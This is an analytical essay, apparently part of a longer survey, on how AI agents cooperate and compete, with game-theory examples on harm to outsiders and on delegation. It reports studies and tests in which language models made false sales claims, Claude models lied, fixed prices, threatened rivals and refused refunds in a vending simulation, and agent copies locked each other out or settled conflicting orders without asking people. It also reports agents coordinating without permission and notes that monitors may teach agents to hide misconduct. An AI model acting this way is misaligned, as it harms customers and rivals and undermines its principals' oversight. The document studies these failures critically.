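Self-play helped every model, but much less when the model had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Ordinary training on mathematics problems raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 46.0, slightly above its score after self-play, so self-play is not uniquely effective. Training against an opponent that keeps improving does seem to help. The same model scored 33.4 after learning the poker game against a fixed opponent, compared with 43.4 after self-play on that game alone.

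Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the poker games examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, probably because few mathematics problems call for it.

Liu and colleagues tested their models only on games with a winner. They did not measure cooperation, and they name cooperative games as future work. In one test game, a player who knows the truth tries to mislead the other, and the smallest Qwen model's win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0% after training. This shows that the model got better at that game, but it doesn't show that the model tends to lie outside it.

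The trading game comes closest to a test of cooperation, since two people who value wheat and wood differently can both gain from a swap. But the scoring turned this mixed-motive game into a contest, because one player's reward was always the negative of the other's and no trade could raise both. A model trained this way might later refuse fair trades, or it might only have become better at arithmetic. Researchers could find out by giving the model a trading game in which each side keeps its own gains.

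### Winning customers, votes and attention

A seller can win customers by making false claims, which is not an option in noughts and crosses. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learn from this kind of competition:

1. The model reads a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. It writes two competing messages based on it, such as two sales pitches.
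2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different personalities. Each compares the messages and picks one, without seeing the original source.
3. The model learns to imitate the message that most of them preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learns to predict what each person thought of the two messages.

After training, the models wrote messages about 1,024 new sources for each task. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims. The table gives results for the second version of the training. Each model competed against an untrained copy of itself, so 50% would mean no improvement.

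| Task | Model | Share of choices won | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more attention while becoming more accurate. In one false claim, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article had reported at least 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouraged harmful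 behaviour more in the social media posts.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen under the other version of the training. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so votes and disinformation did increase together, but the mismatched pair doesn't show how much disinformation accompanies a given gain in votes.

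The trained Llama's improvement in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as simulated customers. The share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points while the share of choices won rose by about six, so the extra misleading pitches could not explain most of the improvement even if every one had won. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, deception looks more like a side effect of learning to write attractive pitches than the main way of winning.

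The simulated customers also could not check the description, return the watch case or warn the next buyer, so they had no way to punish a lie. The two sellers were in a zero-sum contest for each choice, but a false claim harmed the customer, who was not part of that contest. Repeated dealings and reputation might change what such a model learns. The results are therefore most relevant to messages that few readers will check, such as political advertisements.

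The checks covered only the tasks the models had trained on, so we don't know whether a model trained to sell would also lie when summarising a contract. A model trained on messages picked at random would be a useful comparison, because it would separate the effect of competition from that of further training on the model's own writing.

### Claude's vending business

A commercial model provides some evidence, though it is harder to interpret. In Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs, a language model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates, sets prices and handles refunds, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses and can message one another.

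In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training to make it resistant to adversarial agents. Anderson adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training and some business-specific training for Claude Opus 4.8.

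Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports part of this account. Anthropic says it trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. But the passage concerns Vending-Bench 2 rather than the Arena, does not mention cartels, and does not separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

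Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lying about refunds or similar deception by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, which contradicts the claim that all such behaviour disappeared. In one run, the model joined a price-fixing scheme and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price.

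The behaviour also predates Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of an earlier model's system card, mentions price collusion and deception. In an example from the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

| Model | Business and adversary training | Lying | Price-fixing | Best reported balance |
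|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | $8,017 |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | Removed | None found | Yes, less often | $5,787 |

If Opus 4.6 had the same training, Anderson's account may be right about the cause of the lying but not about when it began. If it did not, something else can produce the same behaviour. In either case, price-fixing continued after the training was removed. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents also charged high prices without such training.

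Removing the training seems to have made Opus 4.8 worse at business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes its weaker results to these two problems, being easier to scam and worse at bargaining. However, with the same training but a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8's balance nearly doubled, from $2,992 to $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and made it forget more. Opus 4.7 still earned more at the lower setting, with $7,971.

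The two models differed in honesty, but neither document establishes Anthropic's explanation for the difference. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and neither document compares two models that differ only in this training. Anthropic may have better evidence internally. Even if the explanation is right, the habit only carried over to a setting similar to the training, since a model trained partly on business skills behaved badly in a simulated business.

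Andon Labs also noticed that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. If these stated reasons reflect what drives the behaviour, Opus 4.8 might collude more where it expects no penalty. But Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, so its conduct there may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

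### Agents with incompatible orders

Agents can also come into conflict without being trained to compete. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language within four hours. At the start, none of them knew about the others. The situation resembles the game of chicken, because each agent does best if the others give way, but if none does, no version stays in place for long.

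All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own work to protect it. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the endings into four groups:

- In a truce, all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
- In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out.
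- In an ending by passivity, all but one of the agents gave up.
- The remaining runs never settled.

Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each model had 120 runs, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

In some Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out, then undid the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to cooperate are separate, and that a more capable model can take forceful action more quickly.

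A truce also does not always serve the people who gave the orders. In many successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest over whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their orders. Both outcomes count as truces, but only asking a person left the decision with the people who gave the orders.

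Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether competitive or cooperative training made the difference. Each run also used copies of a single model, as self-play tests in Hanabi do. Testing Mythos 5 alongside models from other companies would show whether it can make peace with agents that reason differently.

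### Larger teams and identical members

In another experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, and a change was *merged* when it became part of the main version. The share of proposed changes that were merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both left most unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members whose work might conflict, and a team of 80 has 3,160.

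Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding other agents' work. Anthropic measured file sharing by averaging the fraction of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is low because most of its work is in a file it hardly shares. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes.

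The merged share is therefore a poor measure of cooperation on its own, because agents can raise it by working separately. It doesn't measure quality either, since all the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

When a job divides easily, working together may bring no clear gain in efficiency. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. But the agents with the forum processed about four times as much text and also searched code that the independent agents had not been told to examine. Within the same code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

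Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, each kept resubmitting its jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This is a tragedy of the commons like the one in Harvest, but these similar agents reached the same harmful solution almost immediately.

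Similarity could in principle help agents cooperate, because two players who are certain to make the same choice in the donation game should both give. But copies may also defect together, as Anthropic's agents did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

### Training agents to serve a team

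Cooperative training carries the opposite risk, that agents will follow one another too readily. In many current systems, an agent called an *orchestrator* divides a large task and gives the parts to *subagents*. A developer can train subagents by rewarding them for completing their parts. A subagent that questions every assignment would slow the team down, so this training may teach subagents to do what another agent asks.

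In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated without permission during tests in which they were supposed to work separately. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training subagents to serve an orchestrator was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. If so, the agents carried a habit suited to working under an orchestrator over to messages from other agents that had no authority to give them orders.

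The explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. Anderson reports OpenAI's view second-hand and does not compare agents that had this training with agents that did not. He suspects that Anthropic trains its subagents in a similar way, and he argues that confirming this would help. If agents coordinate only after subagent training, developers can change that training, but the problem will be harder to remove if agents also learn to recruit one another simply because it helps them complete difficult tasks.

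Other tests show that language models can give too much weight to what a group already believes. In one, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts showing that the other was better were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36%. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so for most models, discussion reinforced the misleading evidence they shared.

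An agent that ignored the others would also do badly, because it needs their facts. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic notes that making agents generally more sceptical would help in the second test and hurt in the first. Neither test shows where the habit comes from, because Anthropic did not vary the training.

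According to the system card for Opus 4.8, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute examined the model's behaviour in 346 test scenarios, looking mainly for attempts to weaken AI safety measures. They found only one clear instance of seriously concerning behaviour, in which Opus 4.8 was following instructions from another AI system. A single case can't establish a pattern, but excessive deference would produce this kind of failure.

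A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one as a subagent and the other working alone. Researchers would then interrupt both with requests that conflict with their assignments, sent by an orchestrator, a fellow agent or a stranger. If subagent training makes models more likely to give in to such requests, the first copy should do so more often, including when the sender has no authority over it.

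Rewarding agents for their individual contributions might make them less deferential, but Anderson expects other problems. Agents could claim credit for work they did not do, or hide their own work so that others cannot copy it. OpenAI Five's fully shared rewards avoided these incentives, but shared rewards are harder to learn from. Agents trained to hold firmly to their task under pressure from others may also resist correction by people.

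## When an agent should cooperate and when it should compete

Before developers choose how to train an agent, they have to decide when it should cooperate. The simplest rule is to cooperate whenever all the parties gain. Suppose two sellers each gain 3 by keeping their prices high, while their buyers lose a total of 8. Suppose also that two drivers each gain 3 by taking turns at a junction, and the drivers behind them gain 2 because the queue clears sooner.

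| | Parties | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two sellers** | 3 + 3 = 6 | −8 | −2 |
| **Two drivers** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 | 8 |

An agent that followed the rule would join both arrangements, because the parties gain the same amount in each. The arrangements differ only in how they affect outsiders.

### Counting outsiders

The rule could be changed so that the agent cooperates only if everyone's gains and losses add up to a positive total, but this would still allow some agreements that harm outsiders. It rules out the sellers' agreement because the buyers lose 8. If they lost 5, the total would be 1, and the agent could take 5 from people who never agreed to the deal.

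A rule against all cooperation that harms outsiders would be too strict. Two bakers who share an oven and sell cheaper bread will take customers from a third baker, who loses money even though nobody cheated. The third baker can still win those customers back with better bread. But when two sellers agree not to undercut each other, buyers have no such remedy, because the agreement removes the cheaper offer they would have taken. A designer therefore has to consider how outsiders lose and whether they could have avoided it, as well as how much they lose.

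Dafoe and colleagues list other kinds of cooperation that societies forbid. Students may not share answers in an exam, and a reviewer for a scientific journal may not ask an author to pay for a favourable report. In both cases, two people gain by undermining a competition that others rely on. An employer learns little from exam results if the students have pooled their answers.

Cooperation can also leave people out by design. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, imagine a carmaker, Edison, that programs its self-driving cars to be especially accommodating to other Edisons to promote the brand. Edison's customers would gain, but drivers of other makes might wait longer to join a busy road.

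### The individual and the planner

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on cooperation problems. A designer who takes the *individual perspective*, such as a firm building a pricing agent, helps one party achieve its goals among other parties, usually by improving that party's skills. A designer who takes the *planner perspective*, such as a competition authority, tries to improve the welfare of a whole population, usually by changing its rules or institutions.

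Taking the planner perspective doesn't settle who belongs to the population. A trade association could plan for all the sellers in a town and still leave out the buyers. It would also be hard to make every agent a planner. A firm would soon replace a sales agent that gave buyers discounts because they needed the money more.

People and firms usually pursue their own goals within rules that others wrote to protect outsiders. These rules protect outsiders only where they cover what the agents do, and they mostly don't cover pricing programs that keep prices high without any agreement.

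### Is more cooperative skill a good thing?

Developers can't foresee every use of a skill, so they also need to judge whether greater skill at cooperation is good in general. Dafoe and colleagues propose the *Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial*, which holds that large and widely shared increases in this skill tend to improve welfare overall. They support it with a historical argument, which looks only at the structures that survived, and two theoretical ones.

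One is about direct gains, and it has three steps:

1. Cooperation by definition improves the welfare of those who cooperate.
2. Harm to outsiders comes only as a further effect.
3. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains will often outweigh this harm in total.

The first step of the argument holds for a single group if nothing else changes. But when two rival teams each cooperate at the other's expense, every member of both can end up worse off. The second step is true but does not account for the size of the effects. The harm to buyers is a further effect of the sellers' agreement, and it is larger than the direct gain.

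The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about totals. One point in its favour is that buyers can also become better at cooperating. They could offer the sellers 7 to keep prices low. The sellers would accept, since collusion earns them only 6, and the buyers would lose 7 instead of 8. But this is a poor remedy, because the buyers would be paying not to be overcharged. It is also hard to arrange, because each of several thousand buyers would rather let the others pay, whereas two sellers need only each other's consent. The same improvement in skill might therefore help small groups first.

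A defender could reply that large groups have the most to gain because they find it so hard to organise today. If every buyer had a software agent that could join a purchasing group with almost no effort, the advantage might shift to the buyers. This is possible, but a guess. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument depends on the social setting and treat the question as open.

Their other theoretical argument is about *coercion*, which means getting something from others by threats or force. Many cooperative skills also help with coercion. Someone who understands your aims also knows your weak points, and a party that can make binding promises can use the same ability to make threats. Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gets ahead, whereas cooperative gains add up. They find this argument most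 convincing when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive threats, they appeal to deterrence, on the grounds that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards one another.

The gains cancel only if both sides improve by about the same amount. If a supermarket gets a much better negotiating agent than its suppliers can afford, it gets better terms.

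Two players can both end up worse off when each gains the same ability, as a version of chicken in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) helps to show. Each player gets 0 if both give way and −10 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If only one driver can do this, that driver gains a point and the other loses one, compared with both giving way. If both drivers do it, they crash and each gets −10.

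When both drivers can throw out their steering wheels, each wants to do it first. Suppose they do it at the same moment in one meeting out of ten, and crash, and each is equally likely to be first in the other nine. Wins and losses in those nine balance out on average, but each driver loses 10 points in a crash, which averages 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per meeting. Both would be better off if neither could make this threat.

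Deterrence doesn't fully answer this, because it may make fights rarer but worse. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow as the parties become more capable.

Developers can choose which skills to improve. Dafoe and colleagues suggest starting with ways to exchange free, non-binding messages, because a receiver who keeps being deceived can stop listening. They also suggest that contracts between several parties may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. Clifton notes that the law already makes a similar distinction. Courts enforce contracts, but a person who makes a threat typically can't ask to be locked up for failing to carry it out.

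Openness is harder to classify because it can help prevent threats or make them effective. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished. But in a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it.

Despite these objections, the hypothesis is still plausible for skill at reaching mutual agreements, especially in large groups that now fail to organise. It is much less convincing as a claim about every skill that helps with cooperation.

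### What an agent owes its principal

An agent usually makes decisions on behalf of someone else, its principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one agent play on its behalf. It distinguishes *control* problems, where an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, from *cooperation* problems, where the agents fail to work well together.

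In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the coast road to itself. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the coast road.

| | Motorway | Coast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

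Suppose each passenger gets the same payoff as their car. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the coast road, the passengers would get a total of 8 instead of 6. Each car is perfectly loyal to its passenger, so the only problem is the failure to cooperate.

Now suppose the first passenger loves the view and values the coast road at 6 and the motorway at 2, but the first car still uses its old payoffs. The cars might cooperate by splitting up, with the first taking the motorway and the second taking the coast road. The cars' payoffs would total 8, the highest possible, but each passenger would get only 2. If the cars swapped roads, their payoffs would still total 8, and each passenger would get 6. Better cooperation between the cars can't fix this, because the first car's payoffs don't match what its passenger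 wants.

Sourbut and colleagues divide both problems further into alignment and capability, and score each from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is 1 if an agent ranks all outcomes as its principal does, and 0 if it ranks them in reverse.
- *Individual capability* measures how close an agent comes to its best reply to the others.
- *Collective alignment* measures how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group.
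- *Collective capability* measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best result available.

In the original game, the worst equilibrium gives the cars an average of 3 and the best result gives them an average of 4. If each car is capable on its own, a pair that averages 3.5 has a collective capability of 0.5.

The researchers proved a limit on how much welfare the principals can lose, given these scores and the size of each party's payoffs. They also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one score at a time, holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every score. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

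Even perfectly aligned and capable agents may not get the highest total payoff for their principals. If the second car multiplies all its payoffs by ten, it still ranks every outcome as its passenger does, so its alignment score doesn't change. But two cars that maximise the sum of their payoffs will now always give the second passenger the motorway. Gains have to be on a common scale before they can be added up, as with payments between agents.

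The scores also don't measure effects on outsiders. Two loyal pricing agents that cooperated perfectly would score well on every measure of control and cooperation while their customers overpaid, so a designer has to check separately for harm to outsiders.

The original game also helps show when an agent may concede. A car that switches to the coast road leaves its own passenger worse off by 1 and the other passenger better off by 3. If the same cars meet every day, they can take turns, and each passenger will average 4 instead of 3, so conceding serves the car's own passenger too. If they meet only once, the other passenger could pay for the favour, and any price between 1 and 3 leaves both passengers better off.

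If cars neither take turns yielding nor pay each other for it, a car that yields gives away its passenger's time. Many passengers would willingly give up a few seconds to let somebody merge, and a designer could let them set a limit in advance. The agent should ask before exceeding that limit. The Claude agents that settled their conflicting orders with a contest did not ask first. A principal's consent also doesn't justify harm to other people.

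### Always cooperating or responding in kind

An agent that is free to cooperate still needs a policy towards others who don't. Hintze and Adami compared three such policies in a simulated public-goods game, the kind of common-pot game that Geng and colleagues also studied. Each group has five members, who can each contribute 1, so selfish players contribute only if the pot's multiplier, r, is at least 5.

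The simulation began with 1,024 players, each with a 50% chance of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher scores left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. The researchers replaced some of each player's four neighbours with agents that followed a fixed policy. They ran every condition 100 times.

When the agents always contributed, the simulated players behaved as before, and total cooperation rose only because of the agents' own contributions. When each player could set how often the neighbouring agents contributed, the players had the agents contribute and kept their own money. When the agents copied the player, players began to contribute at much lower values of r.

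Suppose r = 3, two of a player's neighbours are agents, and the other two withhold. The table gives the player's payoff.

| Agents' policy | Player contributes | Player withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | (3 × 3)/5 − 1 = 0.8 | (3 × 2)/5 = 1.2 |
| Copy the player | (3 × 3)/5 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 |

Generous agents make the player richer but don't change which choice is better. With agents that copy, the player's decision brings two more payments with it. In general, if a share ρ of the k neighbours copy the player, contributing pays when

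r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

With k = 4, the threshold falls from 5 without agents to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours copy, and to about 1.7 when half do.

Several of the model's assumptions favour imitation. The agents know what the player will do in the same round and copy it without error, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is unrealistic. Each game also has one central player whom all the agents copy. In a real group of three people and two agents, each agent would have to choose whom to copy. If each chose one of the three people at random, a person who contributed would prompt only two-thirds of an additional contribution on average. The threshold would then be 5/(1 + 2/3) = 3 instead of 1.7, so imitation would still help, but by less.

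The finding that players exploit agents they control also depends on whose resources are at stake. In the simulation, the player gave orders to its neighbours and bore none of their losses. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which real people let an agent play for them in a group game. Cooperation increased and groups succeeded more often, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Delegation may therefore be less dangerous when an agent commits its principal's resources rather than someone else's.

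An experiment with people also gives some evidence against relying on imitation alone. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, sometimes with simple bots among them. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Bots that played tit-for-tat did less well.

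Responding in kind can also sustain harmful arrangements such as price collusion. Whether an agent's cooperation is conditional doesn't determine whether it is good for outsiders.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

Sometimes unconditional cooperation is enough. In heavy traffic, small differences in how people drive can build up into *stop-and-go waves*, in which every car repeatedly brakes and accelerates, wasting fuel. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment with 22 cars on a ring road, where one partly automated car smoothed out the waves, saved fuel and reduced heavy braking.

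In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of American universities and their partners, drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the aim was to reduce fuel use for all the traffic, not just the controlled cars. In effect, the designers took the planner perspective while controlling only a few of the vehicles.

The cars used several control methods, according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learned one. Its designers trained it in a simulator that replayed real motorway journeys in a single lane. They added a model of lane changes because other drivers can move into any gap.

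Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested a method based on explicit rules instead of learning. They found that one car using it in one of the four lanes made the surrounding vehicles' speeds steadier and more alike, as measured by a roadside system that could monitor all the traffic. This is encouraging evidence that the ring-road effect also occurs on an open road, but weaker evidence about the fuel saved along a whole motorway. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reported a claim that all vehicles on the road would benefit, but the consortium still had months of data to analyse.

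A self-driving car can smooth traffic without recognising or punishing other drivers. They may move into the gap ahead of it, but they probably can't take much from its passenger, who also benefits from less braking. Always cooperating makes sense when the principal gives up little and nearly everyone nearby benefits. It would be a poor policy in a game where the agent has to clean a river while the others eat the apples.

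### Rivalry under rules

In other settings, an agent does more good by trying to win. Dafoe and colleagues point out that competition can reward effort, bring out private information and direct resources to where they are most useful. It does this only if agents win in ways that outsiders would welcome, such as by offering a lower price or a better product. If a seller can also win by lying to buyers, as some trained language models did, somebody has to prevent this.

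Rules can also make a contest less destructive. Clifton describes an idea from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries want the same territory and agree to simulate the war instead of fighting it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 for the stronger country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 for the weaker. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds and accept its result, the stronger country can expect 60 and the weaker 40.

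Whichever country loses the draw has a reason to fight anyway. The weaker country would get nothing by accepting a loss, but could still expect 20 from a war. The stronger country would be even more tempted to fight if it lost. Rivalry under rules therefore depends on enforcement, or on future dealings that are worth more than the gain from breaking the rules once.

### Questions for a designer

Suppose a haulage firm wants an agent that books unloading times at a busy port and swaps them with other firms' agents. Its designer would have to answer at least the following questions:

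1. Who outside the deal gains or loses? If the firms spread their lorries over the day, people who live near the port will have less traffic. If the agents use the same messages to agree which firm serves which customer, the customers will pay more.
2. What may the agent give away without asking? The firm might accept a delay of half an hour for any lorry and want a person to approve anything longer.
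3. What can the agent observe about its partners? It may see that a lorry missed its time but not that the road was closed, so it should forgive some failures.
4. Which commitments may it make? A promise to give up a time if another firm does the same can help both. The agent has no good use for the power to threaten to block the gate.
5. What happens if every firm uses the same agent? The copies may all ask for the same quiet hour.
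6. Who can check the agent and overrule it? Anderson warns that adding a second language model as a monitor during training may only teach agents to hide bad behaviour, as long as that behaviour still earns a reward. The port would need its own record of who swapped what, and the firms' customers would need somebody with the authority to read it.
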